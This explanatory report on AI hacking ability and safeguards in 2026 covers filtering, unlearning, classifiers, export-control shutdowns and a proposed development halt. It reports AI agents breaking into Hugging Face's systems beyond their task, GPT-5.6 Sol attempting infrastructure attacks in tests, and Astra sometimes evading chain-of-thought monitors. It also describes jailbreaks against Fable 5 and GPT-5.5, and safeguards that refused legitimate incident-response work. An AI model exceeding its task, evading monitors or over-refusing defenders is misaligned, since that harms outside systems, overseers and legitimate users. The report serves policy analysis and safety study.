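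Developers therefore use rough substitutes. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code, the text that programmers write, but blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form that companies ship. A program's maintainers have its source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. This distinction works reasonably well for commercial software, but anyone can read the source code of open-source software such as Linux.

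Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 also depend on what other models can do. Anthropic tries to block the discovery of flaws that no other widely available model could find, but sees a benefit in allowing discoveries that many models could make. By this reasoning, fewer discoveries are worth blocking as open-weight models improve. Such limits can delay the spread of a capability, but they aren't meant to be permanent.

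### Changing what a model learns

Developers can intervene earliest by removing hacking material from the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this approach on medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to related knowledge for the same loss of medical ability. For their largest models, filtering made learning medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the method would have to work on frontier models.

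*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. The resulting models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training.

These are good results, but neither study tested hacking, and there is reason to doubt the results would carry over to it. Much of medicine consists of facts a model can't work out for itself, such as the right dose of a drug, whereas much of hacking consists of reasoning about code in front of it. A filter broad enough to prevent that reasoning would have to remove material on memory, operating systems and networks, which programmers need. Opus 5 is the nearest thing to a full-scale trial, and its hacking skill grew even though Anthropic left out practice tasks, though not necessarily text. A developer also has to choose the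 filter before the most expensive stage of training, so mistakes are expensive to correct.

*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. Researchers train the model further so that it does badly on a chosen subject but keeps its scores on others. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) used this approach on WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that would help an attacker. Scores on offensive questions fell greatly, while general knowledge and harmless computing knowledge changed little.

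*AGT^AO* (2026) also lowered scores on WMDP-Cyber, in a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K3. In one example, a question about how Windows stores passwords, models treated with several of the seven rival methods produced nonsense or gave away part of the answer, while the model treated with the new method politely declined to reply. Declining is better behaviour, but the model may still have the knowledge.

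There is evidence from 2026 that unlearning lowers models' scores on quizzes about hacking. These quizzes don't test whether a model can find a flaw in a real program, and a model that has unlearned facts about known attacks may still be able to devise its own. Rathi and Radford say adversaries can easily bypass most protections added after the main training.

### Blocking what a model can do

Developers of the strongest closed-weight models mostly leave hacking ability in place and try to control its use. They begin by training the model on many harmful requests, including disguised ones, so that it learns to refuse them.

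OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its "cyber jailbreak evaluations", compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what is probably the same test. Other AI models wrote the prompts to get past GPT models, and OpenAI tested each model alone, without the public service's other safeguards. The figures therefore don't mean that Astra helps with 8.5 per cent of the malicious requests it receives from the public.

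The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over Sol. OpenAI chose prompts meant to defeat earlier models, so Sol's low score is partly due to the test's design. Astra had also trained against one source of such prompts, although half of the test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training. At least some of the improvement is real, because Astra also did better than earlier models on a separate test in which unfamiliar attackers could adapt over a whole conversation.

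Even so, a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent would not stop a persistent attacker. If twenty such prompts each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915^20, or 83 per cent. The developer may close the account long before the twentieth prompt, but refusals can't be the only protection. AISI's testers found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

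The next layer is *classifiers*, separate programs that monitor the conversation and can stop it. Anthropic uses two stages for Opus 5. A simple detector, called a probe, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. When the probe flags an exchange, a second AI model examines it and decides whether to block it.

Outside testers had little success against this system. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the harmful test tasks, by a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts per task and also failed. Anthropic still doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust, and a criminal group could spend much more than 100 hours attacking them.

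Stricter classifiers also block more legitimate work. Anthropic blocks what it calls a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests in case some are harmful, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It later relaxed the limits for the less capable Opus 5, where it expects the classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to the older Opus 4.8 by default, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

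Developers can also set limits based on what they know about the customer. When OpenAI considers an account high-risk, it makes Astra refuse most of the dual-use requests that the model would normally allow, and OpenAI's monitoring takes in more context. This spares ordinary customers some of the inconvenience, but it depends on the developer knowing who is behind an account. Resold access, which attackers used in the autumn, makes that harder. OpenAI also plans for the possibility that criminals will take over trusted users' accounts.

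### Why these safeguards do not survive open release

Classifiers, monitoring and account limits run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to people who download a model and run it themselves. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it carries over to downloaded copies, but anyone who has the weights can train them further to weaken or remove the refusals.

Filtering is the most promising option for open-weight models because attackers can't uncover knowledge that the model never learned. But *Deep Ignorance* measured resistance only to attacks that used 300 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the trillions used to train a large model, so a state or a rich company could try much harder. Filtering also works only if the developer chooses to use it.

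Developers can reduce misuse of closed-weight models without giving up general progress, but nobody has yet shown a method that would hold back only the hacking ability of open-weight models.

### When safeguards stop the defenders

Strict safeguards can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found while investigating the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Its security team wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. The company complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

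The team instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen login details in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused. Under Anthropic's categories for Fable 5, investigating an attack is a benign use that the classifiers aren't intended to block, so by that standard the refusals were errors. Such errors are hard to avoid because an investigator's request contains the same commands as an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its limits on Astra will also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses.

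David Sacks, a White House adviser, concluded from the case that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He added that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused.

Sacks's argument is strong for tasks that open-weight models do well. A competent attacker can use one of those models instead, so a closed-weight model's refusal mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules, though it may still slow down careless or unskilled attackers. But his argument is no reason to lift limits on what only the strongest closed-weight models can do, which in July included building the most severe browser exploits. Hugging Face itself said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

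### Checking the user instead of the request

Developers have responded by giving vetted defenders access in stages. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved users look for and confirm vulnerabilities, and businesses can apply for permission to do penetration testing. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak Blue, started with a limited number of organisations. In OpenAI's tests, Sol and Astra completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities when they had this access.

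Staged access deals with the dual-use problem more directly than a classifier can, because it uses information about the person that isn't in the request. But it makes trusted accounts more valuable to steal, and defenders need to be approved before an emergency. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through several internal systems over a weekend, when a company that had never applied would have had little chance of getting approval in time. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

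## What happened when access to the strongest models was withheld or cut off?

In 2026 Anthropic, the US government and OpenAI each temporarily kept strong AI hacking abilities from most users. Anthropic withheld a whole model, then released a successor with safeguards to the public nine weeks later. The government cut off access to two models for less than three weeks, and OpenAI delayed a release by several weeks. In the first two cases, another developer had a comparable model before the restriction ended. A narrower restriction, which lets the public use a model but gives only vetted defenders its full hacking abilities, has lasted longer. Governments had earlier tried to control encryption in the 1990s and hacking tools after 2013, but they loosened both sets of rules.

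### Mythos Preview, April to June

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in free use.

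According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got into the restricted model on the day it was announced and kept using it, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems. The users reportedly had access to the service rather than a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. But each partner or supplier given access adds more people whose accounts could leak.

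The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 120 organisations in total access to Mythos, partly for security reasons and partly because it doubted there was enough computing power for all users. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported on 1 May. A month later, after more talks with the government, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

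Even then, the programme gave only about 200 organisations access to the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, so at most one in a thousand had access. The programme could help many more, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It thought a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital outside the programme could benefit from its suppliers' repairs, but it could not use the model to check its own network.

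OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Anthropic's restricted model on AISI's network tests within about three weeks. GPT-5.5 was weaker at building exploits, so Anthropic's restriction probably kept that skill scarce for longer. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five months later.

In the same post, dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how fast the company moved from a handful of users to a public version. Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, so the work may have been finished that week. Outsiders can't tell how much competition from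 OpenAI affected the timing.

The nine-week restriction let the first partners search their own software before the public had any version of the model, and they found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The version with fewer safeguards is still restricted, but since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's price for its strongest cyber model has fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens, so vetting is now a bigger obstacle than cost for most professional users.

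### The June directive

On 2 June President Trump ordered US agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used compulsory powers against Anthropic. It sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
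|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person uses either model, and Anthropic turns both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

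Officials gave several reasons. In his letter, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic declined to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic had made much the same argument for Glasswing, that defenders should get time to prepare.

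A senior official also complained, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic did not take requests to fix the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic denies this and says the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Amazon reported the jailbreak after its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. It reports that when Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.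 Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but its account names the models, so others can check it.

Riegler and colleagues see the dispute as one about measurement, because there was no agreed way to measure how much a jailbreak added to what other public models could already do. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with its Glasswing partners. The scale is based on how much capability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could find the technique. A jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result with similar effort. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero.

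Much of the criticism concerned the law. The Harvard Law Review notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, yet restricted access for foreign nationals of every country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US had never before enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. The US had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export.

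Other critics objected to the process. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the order contradicted the voluntary approach Trump had just chosen. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

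The critics also thought the shutdown had hurt the wrong people. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says the shutdown harmed defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had read the findings and thought Amazon had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI".

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic mainly objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. That is a good argument against treating every jailbreak as grounds for a recall, but not against recalling a model after a severe one. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear criteria.

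The government and Anthropic settled the matter with tests. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. That order makes sense if the government was concerned about who would use the models, because the exemption covered only named organisations and their staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

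The shutdown lasted 19 days for the public. The government gained a fix for one technique, a promise of earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and leverage over other developers. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme. The directive did much less to keep foreign actors from obtaining hacking ability. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, and Zhipu released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the same month. It is unclear how much the government could have strengthened its own systems in under three weeks.

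The cut-off may even spread capability faster in the long run. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe and China then built their own systems and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Few countries could afford to build their own frontier models, but a government worried about another cut-off can download an open-weight model now.

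### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

A model that OpenAI rates "Critical" can still be released, but the developer must have stronger safeguards during development and before launch. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for several weeks to work on preventing malicious users from attacking well-protected systems with it, and on preventing the model from launching attacks on its own, as earlier models had done at Hugging Face.

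To study the second problem, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test its models had been working on when they broke into Hugging Face. It gave models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI built the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations nobody has thought of.

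OpenAI also monitors Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring has become harder. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there, and when testers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, because its tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules. OpenAI itself set the threshold, decided that Astra met it and judged the safeguards good enough.

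On release, ordinary customers could use Astra for most purposes, but it refused many hacking requests. A small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and more defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would be more disruptive than it ultimately wanted and might occasionally pause work that had little to do with security. People using OpenAI's own apps might be able to review a paused action and continue, but in other companies' software built on Astra, the task would stop.

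Glasswing partners had the model for nine weeks before the public had any version of it. Astra's public version came out at the same time as the first testers got access, so defenders are ahead only to the extent that the public version's safeguards hold. A serious jailbreak in the first week would have erased most of that advantage. But OpenAI's approach let far more people use the model for other purposes.

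A rival seems to have reached a similar level by November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that model at 76.3 per cent on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attack scenarios, and a model it calls GPT-6 Cyber at 61 per cent. The two companies' scores come from different tasks, so they can't show which model is better. Open-weight models had not caught up by early December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro still could not solve Zero Energy.

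### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign adversaries would use it to communicate without American intelligence listening in.

Companies could fairly easily export weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tried a million keys a second would try them all in about 13 days. The same computer would need about 10^25 years to try all the values of a 128-bit key, which American customers could buy.

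Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon went abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also legally exported the program's code as a printed book, which people overseas scanned. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and federal judges began to treat source code as protected speech. The Clinton administration eased the export rules in 1996 and removed most of the remaining limits in 2000.

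Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the export controls on strong encryption failed, which is true for determined adversaries, who could get it from PGP or a foreign supplier. But the controls probably delayed its use by ordinary people, who used whatever came with their browser. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that an attacker could force a visitor's browser to use them.

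### Intrusion software after 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. The agreement isn't binding, and each member writes the controls into its own law. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", mainly because European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. The rule covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating the spyware, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. It did not cover the spyware itself, which can end up on a victim's computer in any country.

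Security researchers objected that this described much of their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often has to write an exploit and send it to the software's maker, who may be in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, some just to discuss flaws with its own staff abroad. That year HP found the legal position too complicated and withdrew its sponsorship of a contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate new exploits so that manufacturers can fix the flaws.

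The department abandoned its draft, and the United States renegotiated the controls with the other members. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. In 2022 the US brought in a narrower rule with further exceptions for defenders. The controls on spyware survived, but only after the members exempted much ordinary defensive work. They also never bound countries outside the arrangement, such as China, or Israel, where some of the best-known spyware companies are based.

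### How far the likeness holds

The June directive repeated the main mistake of the intrusion software rule. Amazon's researchers had asked a model to find flaws, as defenders do every day, and the government responded by shutting out defenders along with everyone else. Like Google in 2015, Anthropic faced a rule that covered its own foreign employees. In 2017, negotiators solved this by exempting particular activities. In June 2026, the Commerce Department instead exempted particular organisations, which is quicker but leaves out every defender who isn't on the list.

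The comparison with encryption is weaker, because Zimmermann could write PGP, an encryption program, on an ordinary computer. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual scale for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, so a government can at least identify them. Nobody could switch off copies of PGP, but a developer can switch off a closed-weight model within hours, as Anthropic did in June.

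Hardware is a much weaker barrier to repeating what someone else has already achieved. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a training run costs C today, the cost of matching it t months later is about:

C × 2^(−t/8)

A training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $38 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. The research measured general language ability, so the trend may differ for hacking skill. But if the estimate is roughly right, a country or company that can't afford to train a frontier model could still afford to train one as capable as those of two years earlier.

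Open-weight models are much closer to encryption software, since anyone can copy them once a developer has published the weights. To restrict access, a government would have to persuade every developer near the frontier, including those in China, not to publish. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025, the first to cover model weights, applied only to closed-weight models. The Trump administration cancelled it that May, before its main requirements took effect. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn conclude in *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026) that controls on access can only be temporary.

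However, a temporary control can be more useful against hacking than it was against encryption. In the 1990s, an adversary that obtained a strong encryption program could use it for years, so the delay gained American intelligence little beyond the messages it read in the meantime. Delaying a hacking model by a few months gives software makers time to repair the flaws it would have found. Once attackers get the model, those repairs still protect the people who have installed them.

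## Would a halt in development be futile, or would it buy time?

The restrictions of 2026 limited who could use existing models. A halt in development would also stop developers from building more capable ones, at least for a while. Critics object that a halt would achieve nothing because rivals would carry on. They are mostly right about a halt by a single company. Their objection is weaker against a halt by all the leading American developers, because the companies trailing them seem to rely on them for part of their progress. It is weakest against an agreement that includes China, but such an agreement would only work if the United States and China could each check that the other had stopped.

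### The futility objection

Ji and Lohn argue in CyberScoop that controlling AI is "nearly impossible" while foreign companies race to build stronger models and publish them, and that investing in defence is the only long-term solution. They were writing about limits on access, but the same reasoning applies to a halt in development:

1. Other developers reach the leaders' level of capability within months.
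2. Some of those developers will not stop.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights after its developer has published them.
4. A halt by only some developers therefore just delays the capability, and it costs defenders the lead they get from having the strongest models first.

Other developers catch up quickly, as the lag of four to seven months for open-weight models shows. But such lags were measured while the leaders kept advancing and others could learn from them. They show how fast a developer can repeat what someone else has done, which is easier than doing it first.

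It is also likely that some developers would carry on unless someone made them stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that AI may soon need to slow down, but that no company can afford to brake alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so a promise to stop is worthless without penalties. What the companies' leaders say in public describes an easier problem, in which each would slow down if the others did but fears being the only one. Suppose that, compared with racing, a company gains G from slowing down if the others do too and loses B if they don't. It should slow down if it thinks the probability that the others will is above:

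B / (G + B)

If the harm from being left behind would be four times the benefit of a joint slowdown, a company needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that its rivals will slow down too. Outside inspectors could provide that confidence. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. However, their statements don't bind Chinese companies, and American politicians cite China as a reason not to act. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium on these grounds the next day.

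Nobody can recall published weights, so a halt cannot stop the spread of models that are already public. But open-weight models had not reached the level of GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so a halt could still affect when they do. If anything, the fact that weights can't be recalled is a reason to act before they are released.

Defenders may lead attackers by having a stronger model, or by having had time to repair the flaws that a model at a given level can find. A halt in development shrinks the gap between the models, but it can give defenders more time for repairs.

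### A twelve-month halt, worked through

Suppose the leading developers stop for 12 months. Their followers are 6 months behind, and capability, measured by time horizon, doubles every 4.7 months. Set the leaders' level at the start of the halt to 1. The followers reach that level at month 6 by repeating what the leaders have already done. After that, their progress depends on how fast they can go with nobody ahead of them. If they advance at a fraction k of the old pace, their level at month t is:

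2^(k(t − 6)/4.7)

Followers who are fully independent of the leaders (k = 1) reach 2.4 times the leaders' level by month 12, as they would have without a halt. Followers who depend wholly on the leaders (k = 0) stall at level 1.

| Scenario | Leaders at month 12 | Followers at month 12 | When followers reach 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 5.9 | 2.4 | Month 12 |
| Halt, independent followers | 1 | 2.4 | Month 12 |
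| Halt, followers at half speed | 1 | 1.6 | Month 18 |
| Halt, wholly dependent followers | 1 | 1 | Month 24 |

The last column assumes that the leaders resume at their old pace after month 12.

If the followers are independent, the halt gives nobody more time to prepare for level 2.4. It also removes the defenders' head start, because the leaders would otherwise reach that level at month 6, and vetted defenders could use their model for half a year before the followers caught up. Under the halt, the followers get there first, and if they publish the weights, attackers and defenders receive the model on the same day.

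Even then the halt would have one benefit, because without it somebody would have a model at level 5.9 by month 12. A spy agency could steal that model, or the model could attack outside systems during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July.

If the followers are wholly dependent, defenders still lose their advantage in models, because both sides have equally capable ones from month 6. But attackers then stay at a level defenders have had from the start, and they get stronger models a year later than they otherwise would. That year would greatly help an organisation that needs 18 months to replace an old network.

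A halt would buy less time if the leading developers used it to prepare for rapid progress afterward. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, warns that companies might stockpile training data during a pause and that people would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

### How much do the followers depend on the leaders?

The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Chinese developers have stayed close to the American frontier for two years by using Nvidia chips smuggled into China, renting Nvidia chips in data centres just outside it, and distilling the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American developers moved to block all three. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six, but the curbs are too recent for anyone to have measured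 their effect.

China's own chips are far behind. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. The gap in chip production is wider still. Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

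These figures suggest that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to copying. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, as in the research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a company with 7 per cent of a leader's computing power would need about two and a half years to match it through better methods alone. The measured lag is only a few months. Alternatively, the comparison of two data centres may exaggerate the Chinese developers' disadvantage.

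A halt by American developers would probably slow Chinese companies less than their copying of American models suggests. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power that China can use remotely at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That access depends on chips and data centre owners, not on American models. If American developers stopped training and the rented data centres stayed open, Chinese companies would lose the models they copy but keep the chips. Renting chips might also become cheaper if the leading developers needed fewer of them.

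Moonshot's progress from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that AI developers behind the leaders can train hacking skills into their models without copying them from American ones. But this progress only brought Moonshot closer to the leaders. No open-weight model has yet led the field in hacking, so nobody has seen what the followers would do if the leaders stopped.

The evidence therefore suggests an outcome between the two extremes. Followers would keep advancing, but probably much more slowly, because they would have fewer chips and nothing to copy. If they advanced at half speed, a 12-month halt by the leaders would delay attackers' access to level 2.4 by about six months. Half speed is a guess, and the true figure could easily be a quarter or three quarters.

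Curbs on chips and distillation slow the followers immediately, which lets the leaders stop for longer before anyone overtakes them. If the lag were nine months instead of six, even fully independent followers would end the 12-month halt at 1.6 times the leaders' level rather than 2.4 times. But a later American halt would do less to slow a follower that had already lost access to American models.

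### The case for stopping before the next level

Supporters of a halt worry that damage could grow faster than anyone can repair it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of two things that changed his mind about slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

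Amodei's timescale is short but not absurd. He gives no calculation for this forecast, and nothing attackers have done so far comes close to what he predicts. But the swarm did break into a real company, and the models released since then are much better at hacking.

Some weaknesses that AI discovers would also take much longer to fix than a normal software flaw. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Maintainers can often fix a faulty program within days, but replacing an encryption standard usually takes years because software and hardware all over the world have to change. If a stronger model made such an attack practical,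 defenders would have much too little time to prepare.

A halt is also easier to organise now, while the most capable models depend on huge data centres that few companies own. Better methods and cheaper chips will gradually let more developers reach any given level of capability.

The main drawback of a halt is that defenders would also have to do without stronger models. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious use of AI. A halt would delay the tools defenders need most if finding flaws is the slowest part of defence, but they would gain more from time than from a better model if the slowest part is testing and installing fixes. Ji and Lohn think the real difficulty is making sure that patches work and installing them on key systems without causing problems. They see this as a reason to invest in defence, but it is also a reason to want more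 time.

### Who would have to stop?

A halt by one company buys very little time. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, which are that several well-resourced developers in several countries stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. Fudan University summarises Anthropic's reasoning that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. A company can still use the time to secure its own systems, as OpenAI did in August, and this reduces the danger from its own models whatever its rivals do.

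The leading companies could stop together. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a five-step scheme that would make this automatic. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work of their own. They then study the capability, add precautions and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Under this scheme, OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra could have led its rivals to pause work on hacking ability as well. In practice, OpenAI delayed one release, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 two months later.

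Competition law is an obstacle because companies that agree with each other to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

A US law would bind companies that refused to join. AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a slowdown with almost no preparation, and suggests several designs. In the simplest, companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers, leaving none for training. A milder version would reserve 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish. Another would allow companies to use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious would cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors, at a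 level such as 1 per cent a month.

The project argues that a US-only slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. The slowdown would still have to be fairly short. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

| Who stops | Who could carry on | Probable delay to attackers | Main obstacle |
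|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its American rivals | Days to weeks | Lost business |
| Leading companies | Smaller American firms, Chinese developers | Months | Competition law, and cheating |
| The United States, by law | Chinese developers | Months, more if followers depend on American models | Opposition in Washington |
| The United States and China, with verification | Secret projects, and countries outside the agreement | As long as the agreement holds | Proving that both have stopped |

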